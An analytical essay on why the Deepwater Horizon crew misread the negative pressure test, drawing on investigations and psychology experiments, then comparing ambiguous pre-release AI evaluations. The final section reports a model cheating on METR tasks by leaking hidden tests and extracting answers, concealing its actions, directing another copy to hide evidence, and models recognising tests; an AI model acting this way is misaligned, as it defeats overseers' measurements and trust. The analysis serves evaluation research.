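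Later that month the commission posted on its website a chart of 11 decisions that had raised risk and might have saved time, then took it down. Howell (2010), reporting for the news service Greenwire, noted that the chart was harsher than Bartlit's remarks. The commission's spokesman told ProPublica, in an article republished by Facing South, that the commission stood behind the chart "100 percent" and had removed it only because some commissioners had not yet seen it. The nine decisions in the final report by Bartlit's team are evidently a version of the same list. The team wrote that one could reasonably infer that cost and time overruns had "an effect, conscious or unconscious, on decision making".

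The November and February statements are compatible. Requiring a conscious choice of money over safety sets a very high standard, because people who skip a precaution usually believe it is unnecessary. Cocales thought the cement would probably be fine. Bartlit could truthfully say he had found no one who knowingly traded lives for money, but that left open whether BP's priorities had made it easier to think precautions unnecessary.

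### How cost could have led to the misreading

Cost pressure could have affected the test in three ways. The men on the drill floor might have hurried, earlier decisions to save money might have made the test harder to read, or a rushed planning process might have left the men without a proper procedure.

The claim that people on the drill floor were rushing has the least support. Bartlit's team reported that witnesses almost uniformly denied feeling any unusual pressure from cost or time, and cited Guide, Sims, Patrick O'Bryan and Ronnie Sepulvado. The first three were managers, and Sepulvado had left the rig before the test. None of the four helped interpret the test, and all of them worked for BP, so their denials are weak evidence about whether the crew rushed. Sepulvado did say that the cost of the well was a concern and that he knew the rig was running behind.

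The men spent three hours on the test, which is better evidence against haste. Haste is also a poor explanation for the Transocean crew's actions, because BP paid Transocean by the day and a longer test would have cost the company nothing. Jason Anderson, who according to the BP witnesses offered the bladder effect as an explanation, worked for Transocean. The crew could still have cared about speed as a point of pride. Steve Lewis, a drilling expert, told the commission that "drillers drill against each other" to be the fastest.

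BP's code of conduct also told employees to stop work if they had safety concerns and promised not to tolerate retaliation against them. Nobody used this policy that evening, and its existence does not prove that people felt free to use it, but no witness has described being afraid to do so.

Earlier savings that confounded the test are much better documented than any cost pressure the crew felt that night. BP chose the spacer to avoid having to dispose of it on shore, and that spacer probably produced the false zero on the kill line, the one reading that seemed to support a pass. BP also skipped the cement log, the one survey that could have revealed the bad cement before the test. Even a crew with no interest in the budget would have seen the same readings on the two gauges.

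The spacer explains only part of the error. The 1,400 psi on the drill pipe was enough to fail the test whatever the kill line showed, so the spacer made the misreading easier but not reasonable. The evidence is strong that BP was avoiding disposal of the spacer material, and fairly strong that the spacer blocked the kill line. It is much weaker on whether the men would have rejected the bladder effect if the line had been clear.

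Late planning is also well documented, but it is only loosely connected with cost. In March O'Bryan listed the "just in time delivery of well plans" among the problems he wanted his managers to discuss. In a draft reply, Sims wrote "Nothing is going to change!" and "Lots of stress in the system." On 17 April Guide wrote to Sims, his superior, that there had been so many last-minute changes in four days that the well site leaders were at their wits' end and "flying by the seat of our pants". Sims replied that he had to go to dance practice and suggested talking that afternoon. According to the government, they never discussed the warning. The United States quoted the April exchange in a 2012 court filing.

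The late changes affected the test. Morel sent the final procedure to the rig on the morning of the test, and it did not explain what to do if the test failed. But Guide blamed the confusion on a reorganisation that had separated the engineers from the operations staff, not on the budget. He complained that the engineers worried too much, writing that "this huge level of paranoia from engineering leadership is driving chaos". The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement found that nine BP employees responsible for the well had been in their posts for less than six months.

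Cost may have contributed indirectly to the missing instructions. BP paid for the rig whether or not it was working, so the engineers planned each step while the crew finished the one before. Stopping for a week to write and check a procedure would have cost about $3.7 million in rig hire alone. But the team knew it would have to test the well before leaving and could have written most of the procedure weeks earlier, so poor organisation explains the missing instructions at least as well as cost pressure does.

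Comparing Macondo with other wells could help show whether cost pressure contributed to the misread test. If crews on late or expensive wells misread tests more often than crews on wells that are on schedule, cost pressure would be a more likely cause. The investigations did not make this comparison. BP's figures show that Macondo was among its slowest and most expensive wells, but not whether such wells have more accidents. Even if they did, the result would be hard to interpret, because difficult rock makes a well both late and dangerous. BP's request for $27 million in March was for mud losses and well control trouble, which would have raised the risk of a blowout even without cost pressure.

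### The price of another test

The rig cost $533,000 a day, or about $22,000 an hour. Five hours, a generous allowance for flushing out the spacer and repeating the test, would have cost about $111,000. That is less than 0.1% of the $142 million BP had spent on the well, and about 1% of the approved money it had left. The true cost would have been higher because other crews and vessels were also on hire. At Bartlit's all-in cost of $1.5 million a day, five hours comes to about $313,000, or 0.2% of the money spent.

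Repeating the test was also worth the money on purely commercial grounds. If a blowout would have cost BP only the $142 million already spent, ignoring the crew, the rig and the sea, paying $111,000 to avoid that loss made sense as long as the chance of a leak was more than about 1 in 1,300. At the higher hourly cost, the threshold was about 1 in 450. Even someone who had been very confident in the cement beforehand, and who gave the bladder effect an even chance of being real, should have put the chance of a leak at around 1 in 50.

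So nobody who did this sum could have accepted the test to save money. If cost pressure played a part, it must have influenced people without their calculating the savings, or affected decisions where more money was at stake. The sleeve decision saved $2.2 million, and skipping the log saved several hundred thousand. Each of these savings looked safe because another safeguard remained. Cocales could accept a poor cement job because BP could repair it, and BP could do without the log because a negative pressure test would follow. Bartlit's team thought that BP's drive for speed encouraged its staff to treat such redundancies as inefficiencies. By the evening of 20 April, the test was the last check before the mud came out, and skimping on it would have saved very little.

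The way BP counted time may also have influenced which precautions seemed worthwhile. A repeated test would have appeared in the records as lost hours, while a blowout it prevented would not have appeared at all. On the day of the accident a contractor, Ross Skidmore, asked for an extra run to clean the wellhead before the crew fitted the lockdown sleeve. Guide refused. "We will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed," he wrote, and asked how it would help BP to lead its sector. Any precaution that works is open to the objection that no one will know whether it was needed. Guide later explained that the crew would already have washed out the debris, and Bartlit's team could not say that his refusal had increased the risk.

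A crew used to this reasoning would weigh the cost of another test only if someone thought one was needed. No account of the evening mentions anyone proposing another test after the kill line had stayed quiet for thirty minutes, so nobody had to reject one as too expensive. The witnesses who said they felt no pressure may therefore have been telling the truth, even if years of counting hours had made them quicker to consider a problem solved.

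## Accident research and experiments on why people accept a weak explanation

Accident researchers have asked why the men in the drill shack settled for an explanation that no engineer has since defended, even though they were standing on top of the well, talked for 80 minutes and could have run another test at very little cost. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation, and *Everything was fine* (2015), by the Aberdeen researchers Roberts, Flin and Cleland, both go through the test step by step. The second title comes from what Jason Anderson, the toolpusher, told his superior Randy Ezell by telephone at 9:20 p.m., when oil and gas had been entering the well for about half an hour.

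### Fifty tests without a failure

Donald Vidrine, who accepted the test, gave sworn evidence for Robert Kaluza's criminal trial in February 2016, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board drew on it. He recalled taking part in about 50 negative tests, none of which had failed to his knowledge.

Fifty passes are evidence that the fifty-first test will pass. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the record, which makes the chance of failure 1 in 52, or about 2%. If the 1,400 psi reading was 90 times as likely with failed cement as with sound cement, as assumed earlier for illustration, the reading should raise that estimate to about 64%. Vidrine's experience justified surprise at the reading, but not dismissing it. His record may also be less reliable than it looks, because a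 crew that explains away a high reading will remember that test as a pass.

He also told BP's investigators that he had been watching for changes in the drill pipe pressure rather than its level. The pressure stayed at 1,400 psi, which he took to mean that no gas was coming up. But a leaking well also settles at a steady pressure once the crew has closed it, so it would meet his standard if he waited long enough. This technical mistake needs no psychological explanation, because even an open-minded person using the same rule would misread the gauge.

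The Board attributes the misreading of the test to confirmation bias, which the psychologist Raymond Nickerson defines as unconsciously gathering and using evidence selectively, in favour of what one already believes. It lists the evidence the men had seen that the well was sound. The crew had regained control after every kick and every loss of mud. Halliburton's cementing engineer had written that the cement job "went well". The well had passed its positive pressure test that morning. Tightening the annular preventer had stopped the leak from the riser, which seemed to prove that the preventer had been the only problem.

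These observations were accurate, but a well with bad cement at the bottom could also have produced them all. The positive test could not check that cement, and the people who complimented the cement job could not see it.

According to the Board, the surviving witnesses described no discussion of whether the well itself was leaking, "as if the crew could not conceive this possibility". But in the timeline that Roberts and colleagues put together, the toolpusher on duty at about 5:20 p.m. thought the well was leaking as the riser level fell, while the well site leader thought the riser was. Wyman Wheeler, the day-shift toolpusher, later said he went off duty about 20 minutes after his replacement, Anderson, arrived. If he was right about the time, he missed much of the discussion that followed.

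The handover between the two well site leaders also went badly. The Board found that Kaluza and Vidrine had understood the situation differently and did not realise it until investigators analysed their conversations. Vidrine testified that he would probably have acted differently had he known what he learned later, but he had every reason to say so and nobody can check it. Still, the shift change replaced the toolpusher who had suspected a problem with the well with one who had a harmless explanation for the pressure, which could have mattered even without any bias.

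### Deference and the wish to agree

The Board treats the discussion in the drill shack as a failure of non-technical skills. These are the mental and social abilities that technical training leaves out: keeping track of a situation, making decisions, communicating, working in a team, leading, and coping with stress and fatigue. Airlines began teaching them, in programmes called crew resource management, after accidents in which the aircraft worked and the pilots knew how to fly. Before the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, junior crew members had hesitated to question their superiors. United Airlines set up the first American programme in 1981, three years after one of its own aircraft crashed.

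The comparison fits some of what happened on the rig. Transocean's 2009 appraisal described Anderson as "extremely competent" and a recognised leader. Kaluza took his word for the bladder effect, and Vidrine, who kept bringing up the pressure, remembered the others teasing him for it. Aviation instructors have drills for both reactions, such as requiring a junior pilot to repeat a concern in set words until the captain responds.

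The Board's list of missing skills is less useful as a diagnosis than it looks, though. The agency matched skills to seven things that witnesses described, and it listed "situation awareness" for all seven. Saying that the men lacked awareness of the well's condition is close to saying that they were wrong about it. Deference to a respected colleague is a more specific explanation, because a witness can confirm or deny it and a company can train people to resist it.

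In examining Vidrine's telephone call with Mark Hafle, the senior drilling engineer in Houston, the court asked what a careful man in Hafle's position should have done, while the Board asked what each man thought the call was for. Hafle had no authority over Vidrine in BP's hierarchy. His role was to advise, and neither man expected him to check a decision made on the rig. Vidrine testified that he could not remember why he had called but knew that it wasn't to discuss the test. Hafle raised an objection, Vidrine answered it, and both went back to discussing the cement plug.

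This explains why the people on the call did not see it as a safeguard, although it looks like one from outside, but it does not excuse Hafle, who knew how doubtful the cement was. The Board concluded that companies that want such calls to protect a well must first decide who is supposed to question whom. Industry guidance from 2014 on crew resource management covers 17 jobs in well operations, but not that of the onshore drilling engineer.

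Reader and O'Connor (2014) reached similar conclusions in *The Deepwater Horizon Explosion*, which also analysed the accident in terms of non-technical skills and combined this with an analysis of safety culture. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *The Deepwater Horizon Explosion*, they worked from the National Commission's account. Their agreement with the Board is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies depend on the same few witnesses.

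Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, gave the best-known account in his book *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). He described the men as having a false picture of the well that their assumptions kept reinforcing, and as affected by groupthink, the tendency of a close group to value agreement over getting the answer right. He also suggested that some of them may have known they were out of their depth and did not want to look incompetent.

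Groupthink fits the end of the discussion better than the rest of it. Doubters usually keep quiet in groupthink, but Vidrine voiced his doubts. The group pressed towards agreement and reached it, but only after a fairly open argument. Fear of losing face is a reasonable guess about men in a competitive trade, but no witness has admitted to it.

Hopkins put more weight on how BP had arranged its staff. A reviewer for the SPE, the oil industry's engineering society, highlights his point that BP's engineers reported to the managers of particular oilfields rather than to senior engineers. An engineer in that position answers to someone responsible for the schedule. Hopkins's argument may explain why the plan for the test was so thin, but it does less to explain why six men in a control room believed in the bladder effect.

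### Instructions that assumed a pass

The mud engineer who wrote the crew's instructions worked for M-I SWACO and had only a general knowledge of negative tests. His list of fluids and volumes covered the test itself in one step: "Close annular and conduct negative test. After successful negative test, open bag" (the bag is the annular preventer). The list had no step for an unsuccessful test. BP said after the accident that it had meant to give "broad, operational guidelines" and had expected the crew to follow its usual practice.

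Roberts and colleagues plausibly argue that a briefing like this primes people to expect a pass, but the missing numbers probably did more harm than the wording. The instructions assumed that each stroke of the rig's pump delivered 0.126 barrels, about 96% of its theoretical volume. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found from the rig's data that the pump was working at 89% to 91%. The plan called for about 805 barrels, so the crew pumped some 45 to 60 barrels less than they thought, and spacer stayed in and below the blowout preventer.

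Nobody on the rig could have seen the shortfall directly, though the first high reading on the drill pipe was a sign of it. The Board believed that written values for the expected and maximum acceptable pressure would have helped the crew catch it before the test began.

An expected value on the sheet also means that a man who thinks a reading is too high no longer has to win an argument against more experienced colleagues. Instead, the colleagues have to explain why they want to ignore the number.

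Signal detection theory, which grew out of the problem of telling radar echoes from noise, offers a way to set such a limit. Tabibzadeh, von Winterfeldt and Meshkati (2018), in *A Signal Detection Model to Interpret Safety Tests in Offshore Oil Drilling*, apply it to the negative pressure test. An observer can raise a false alarm or miss a real leak, and the best place to draw the line depends on how likely a leak is and what each error costs. In the theory's standard form, the observer should treat the well as leaking whenever

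(chance of the reading if the well leaks) ÷ (chance of the reading if it is sound) > (odds that it is sound) × (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a missed leak)

With the earlier figures of 10 to 1 odds that the cement is good, $111,000 for repeating the test and $142 million for a missed leak, the right-hand side is 10 × 111,000 ÷ 142,000,000, or about 1/128. So a reading should count as a pass only if a sound well is at least 128 times as likely to produce it as a leaking one.

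The zero reading on the kill line falls far short of this standard. A sound well gives zero every time, so a leaking well would have to give zero less than once in 128 tests. A blocked line would therefore have to be rarer than 1 in 128, on an evening when the crew had pumped 454 barrels of plugging material past the mouth of the line. The 1 in 128 threshold is illustrative, and counting the full cost of a blowout would make it stricter.

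Ezell testified that the crew lacked the training, procedures and experience to interpret a test on both the drill pipe and the kill line. In 2009 the British safety regulator inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea and reported that the company gave staff no training once they were promoted above driller. Anderson, Ezell and Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's manager on the Horizon, all ranked above driller, but the inspection did not cover their rig, which was in American waters.

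The missing criteria also affected people outside the drill shack. Joseph Keith, the mudlogger who was supposed to check the well independently, took no part in the discussion and inferred that the test had passed when the crew moved on to the next job. His check was then no longer independent, because he believed others had already shown the well to be safe.

### Counting explanations

Roberts and colleagues tried to measure which influences mattered. In 317 pages of investigation reports and testimony, they marked every passage relevant to how the drilling crew understood the well. Two people coded part of the material separately and agreed well (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher coded the rest.

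The researchers counted 139 passages about noticing things, 153 about understanding them, and 52 about anticipating what would happen next. They concluded that the crew saw many of the warning signs but did not understand them. The pressure record supports this, since the crew reacted to each rise in pressure. The counts of outside influences should be interpreted more cautiously.

| Influence on the crew | Passages, all sources | Passages in Ezell's trial testimony |
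|---|---|---|
| Experience | 49 | 19 |
| Work environment, including procedures | 39 | 5 |
| Expectations | 29 | 3 |
| Distraction | 11 | 4 |
| Stored knowledge of how wells behave | 5 | 0 |
| Fatigue | 4 | 4 |
| Workload | 1 | 0 |
| Stress | 0 | 0 |

Experience ranks first largely because of Ezell. He worked for Transocean, whose defence was that nobody had trained its crew to interpret a complicated test, so he answered lawyers' questions about training. Stress scores zero, although some people must have felt it. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may reflect the lawyers' view of the accident as much as the crew's. They also point out that several psychologists wrote expert reports for the trial but none testified in its main part.

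Fatigue, for example, could easily be missing from the documents. The driller, Dewey Revette, was on the twentieth day of a 21-day stint of twelve-hour shifts. Workers on the Horizon had said in a safety survey that the last week of a stint left them feeling "like a robot". Anderson was on his sixth day, but he was due to leave the rig the next morning after almost a decade aboard. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board declined to call fatigue a cause because it did not know how much anyone had slept. It also could not show that the visiting executives had distracted the crew. They spent about five minutes in the drill shack, and the discussion of the test continued long after they left.

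### The Sedco 711

Four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew came close to the same accident. On 23 December 2009, the crew of the Sedco 711 was working on a well in the Bardolino field in the British North Sea. They had run a negative pressure test on the only physical barrier between the oil and gas and the rig, and accepted it as a pass. The barrier failed later, while they were replacing heavy fluid with lighter fluid. OE Digital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* quotes the commission's description of mud spewing onto the rig floor before the crew closed the well.

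Transocean concluded in its review that the passed test had "blinkered" the crew to the chance that the barrier might fail. The company prepared a presentation on the incident and, on 14 April 2010, sent an advisory to part of its fleet. Neither reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, who ran their own test six days later. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling counted this among Transocean's management failures. The British authorities also had a report but kept it confidential, and about eight months passed before the public heard of the incident.

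Transocean has argued that the lesson would not have applied, because the North Sea crew were preparing a finished well for production and a different kind of barrier had failed. The commission called these differences cosmetic. A more important difference is that, as far as anyone has reported, the Sedco 711's barrier held during the test and failed afterwards, so nobody there had to explain away a reading like the 1,400 psi.

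So the advisory would probably have done little for the men trying to make sense of the drill pipe gauge. It warned crews to stay alert after a good test, when only one barrier is left and the well is underbalanced. That warning might have helped an hour later, from 9:01, when the pressure began to rise and everyone believed the cement had passed its test.

### What experiments add

Several possible causes can act together in an accident, so researchers need experiments that change one factor at a time to find out whether haste or prior belief, for example, produces an error by itself.

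Peter Wason ran the classic experiment on seeking confirmation in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets that fitted their guess. The real rule was any three rising numbers, so Wason said yes to each of these sets, and the students learned almost nothing from his answers. Only six gave the right rule the first time they announced one.

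The men on the rig did better than Wason's students in that they ran a check that could have proved them wrong. They watched the kill line for thirty minutes, and water might have flowed out of it. Their mistake was in how they weighed two results that disagreed. An experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, published in 1979, is a closer parallel to that mistake. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Each side judged the study it liked to be better done and found faults in the other. Similarly, the men on the rig accepted the zero on the kill line without question, although a blocked line was an obvious possibility, but looked for a way to explain the 1,400 psi.

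William Hart and colleagues (2009) combined 91 studies in which nearly 8,000 participants could choose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. Participants moderately preferred supporting information, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. An effect of that size makes a bias likely in any group, though some members may not share it.

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments tested whether people would agree with a group that was wrong. In work published in 1956, 123 students judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. On those trials, 37% of their answers followed the actors, while people who judged alone were almost never wrong. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996) reviewed 133 such experiments and confirmed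 the effect, though it had weakened in the United States since the 1950s.

Vidrine had nobody in that role. Lee Lambert, the trainee, asked questions and accepted the answers, and Wheeler had gone off shift. The analogy is imperfect because Asch's students could see the lines for themselves and had no reason to think the others knew more. On the rig, deferring to a man with Anderson's record was often sensible, which makes deference harder to train away than conformity in a laboratory.

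Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund (1983) studied how time pressure affects judgement by having people judge a job candidate from a description that gave either the good or the bad information first. The early information influenced people more when they were short of time, and less when they expected to have to defend their judgement to others. Kruglanski later described this reliance on early information as seizing on an answer and then freezing on it.

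Trials with doctors have had mixed results. Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) asked 42 hospital residents to diagnose written cases, and kept telling half of them that they were behind schedule. Those residents scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy, against 0.51 for the others. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2014) gave cases to 204 residents, telling some to be quick and others to be careful and thorough. The quick group took 69 seconds a case and the careful group 89, and both got about 45% right. The results may differ because only the first trial made residents feel they were falling behind, and not because of the time spent on each case.

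Neither result applies easily to a discussion that lasted 80 minutes. If time pressure affected the men at all, it was the slow pressure of a well that was six weeks late, which no trial has tested. Kruglanski's idea that people freeze on an early explanation fits the evening better than his idea that they reach one in haste. Someone raised the bladder effect early in the conversation, and the men spent most of the remaining time fitting the readings to it. His finding about having to defend a judgement is also relevant, since BP's rules did not require anyone on the rig to defend the result to an engineer on shore before going on.

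The research on near misses comes closest to the oil industry's history. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) told NASA staff, contractors and students about a manager who cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and survived only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and far above the one who failed, though all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, people who learned that earlier missions had escaped damage by luck chose riskier actions than people who did not know this.

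The Macondo crew had been through experiences of this kind, such as the kick of 8 March, which they noticed late and then controlled. The Board suggests that such recoveries encouraged a belief that success was inevitable. Dillon and Tinsley's results support this suggestion but do not prove it. They also raise a doubt about whether Transocean's advisory on the Sedco 711 would have worked as a warning, since a crew could have read it as the story of a rig that closed its well in time.

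### Hindsight on one side, low stakes on the other

Everyone who has analysed the test knew how it ended, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of this hindsight bias and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Roberts and colleagues tried to limit the bias by asking why each step had seemed right at the time.

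Hindsight does little to bias the finding that the test failed, because the rule that a failed reading means a failed test was older than the accident. It has a greater effect on explanations of the crew's decisions. Kaluza's trust in Anderson looks like a lapse to an analyst who knows Anderson was wrong, but the same exchange would look like a newcomer learning from an experienced hand if the cement had been sound.

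The greater weakness is that nobody has studied routine tests on wells where nothing went wrong. Deference, fatigue, missing procedures and a strong expectation of success were probably present on hundreds of these wells. To show that any of these factors caused the misreading, researchers would need to know whether it is more common among crews who misread tests than among crews who read them correctly. Tests that crews wrongly accepted on wells that held anyway would be especially useful, but no investigation looks for them. Meshkati and Tabibzadeh (2014), in *A Risk Analysis Study to Systematically Address the Critical Role*, found that most methods of risk analysis for offshore drilling did not deal systematically with human and organisational factors, so companies had little reason to collect such data.

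The experiments were controlled and produced quantitative results, but their participants were mostly students who spent minutes on tasks that posed no danger to them. The doctors judged written cases of hypothetical patients. High stakes might make people more careful, or they might make an alarming answer harder to accept, and we can't tell which from these results. Most of these experiments tested people one at a time, whereas on the rig six men with different employers, ranks and amounts of experience had to agree on an answer.

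Accident research and experiments agree most on how people protect a favoured belief from awkward results, and on how much a lone doubter needs an ally. They differ on haste. Case studies routinely mention the overdue schedule, but the men on the rig spent three hours on a short test, and trials of time pressure on doctors have conflicting results. The evidence from the rig for the role of the missing procedure is strong, but none of these experiments tested it.

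That gap would be fairly easy to close. Drilling crews already train on simulators, and Roberts and colleagues were developing a simulated monitoring task for drillers when they published. A researcher could give crews the Macondo readings, have a respected colleague offer each crew a harmless explanation, and give half the crews a sheet stating the expected pressure and volume. If the crews with the sheet were much more likely to reject the explanation, the bladder effect would look less like a failure of character or teamwork and more like a result of nobody telling the crew what a failed test looks like.

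## How ambiguous results arise in pre-release AI evaluations, and how developers have read them

Companies that develop AI models also have to decide whether to proceed after an ambiguous test result. Before releasing a model, OpenAI and Anthropic test what it can do and how it behaves, sometimes with the help of outside testers. They publish results in a document called a system card, which comes out with the model. Both companies have policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as hacking well-defended systems without human help, and that call for stronger precautions once a model reaches one. Test results often don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold.

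### From test runs to a number

Many evaluations consist of tasks that a program can mark. Testers give the model tools for running code and editing files, have it try each task several times and record whether it succeeds. METR, a nonprofit, turns these results into a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

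According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a whole day. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simple form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

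If b is 1, the horizon is the task length multiplied by the odds of success. A model that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks has odds of 1.5 to 1, so its horizon is 12 hours. At 90% the horizon is 72 hours, and at 97% it is about 260. METR estimates b by fitting all its tasks at once, so these are not its figures. But they show why changing the verdict on a few runs can multiply the horizon many times over when a model already completes most of the longest tasks.

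### Why one result can have several readings

Results can be ambiguous because hard tasks are scarce. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR considers its measurements in that range unstable. If a model solved three out of five such tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Narrowing that to within ten points either way would take roughly 100 tasks. Having one person attempt each task just to confirm how long it takes would require 1,600 hours, or forty working weeks, which is too much work to fit into the weeks before a release.

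When a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this happening with Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

A poor result can also come from poor prompting or tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, raised this objection in *Claude Opus 5*, a post on his newsletter thezvi. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had failed some research experiments, and had idled for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. Mowshowitz argued that any sensible user would have corrected the model and tried again. He is right about what a skilled person could achieve with the model, but the idling is a real limit on what it can do unattended.

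A model might also do badly on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it had an AI system read through the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the same check found many cases of cheating.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognising that it is being tested, mostly affects tests of behaviour. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It makes a good score weaker evidence that a model is well behaved. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a safety test, and a badly behaved one passes 10% of the time when it takes the situation as real. A pass is then ten times as likely from the good model as from the bad one. If the bad model recognises half the tests and behaves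 well in those, it passes 55% of the time, and the same pass is only 1.8 times as likely from the good model.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding tool.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software, though it noted that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

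| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. About seven months earlier, METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, was 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide but usable.

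Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures probably understates its ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes overstates its ability, since most real work has no hidden answer to copy. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

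None of that support came from the test METR had set out to run. The trend is weak evidence about a single model, because it would look the same the day before a sudden jump. The other scores could have revealed a jump, so METR's reading depends mostly on them, and they came from the developer. Later evidence supports that reading, though. In November OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer model, did not reach even the "High" threshold for self-improvement, the level below Critical.

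METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model concealed what it had done, and METR reasoned that if OpenAI was catching and reporting these, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as a systematic effort to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use and its decision not to train the model's written reasoning to look acceptable. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

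The argument is coherent, but it assumes careless misbehaviour is a good guide to careful misbehaviour. A monitor that catches clumsy attempts may still miss careful ones. METR came close to making this point, because the incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

### How long testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. METR wrote, also in April 2025, that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple tools, so its result may have understated what the model could do.

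The evidence for 2026 is mostly dates. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Internal testing therefore lasted at least 27 days. The card has sections on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation company. Either organization may have had less time.

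Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It is a variant of a model that finished training two or three months earlier, in August or September, going by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tested an early version, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz inferred from METR's summary that it had not been able to run many tests. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research at Anthropic, but two of the results it cited were Anthropic's own. In one, the model had solved a clear majority of research tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work.

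METR had much longer for a different job. It worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It then disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. One case can't show that longer access produces better interpretations, but METR probably could not have reached its view from published material.

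More testing time would not solve every problem. METR wrote in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that takes deep access to the developer's systems. The release date may also be the wrong deadline, since models can do damage while the company is still testing them. Anthropic has started to address this with a 14-day wait, announced in late November, before it uses newly trained models in its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

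None of these cases is a documented example of a tester misreading a result because time ran out, and the trials on doctors had mixed results on whether haste causes errors. A short schedule more directly limits what testers can measure.

### Warnings that stopped or delayed a model

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company treating an uncertain result as a bad one. After internal evaluations, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. In August it expanded testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level and limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber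 tools* (2026) reported. The suspicion was right, and acting on it early put the stricter controls in place about three weeks sooner.

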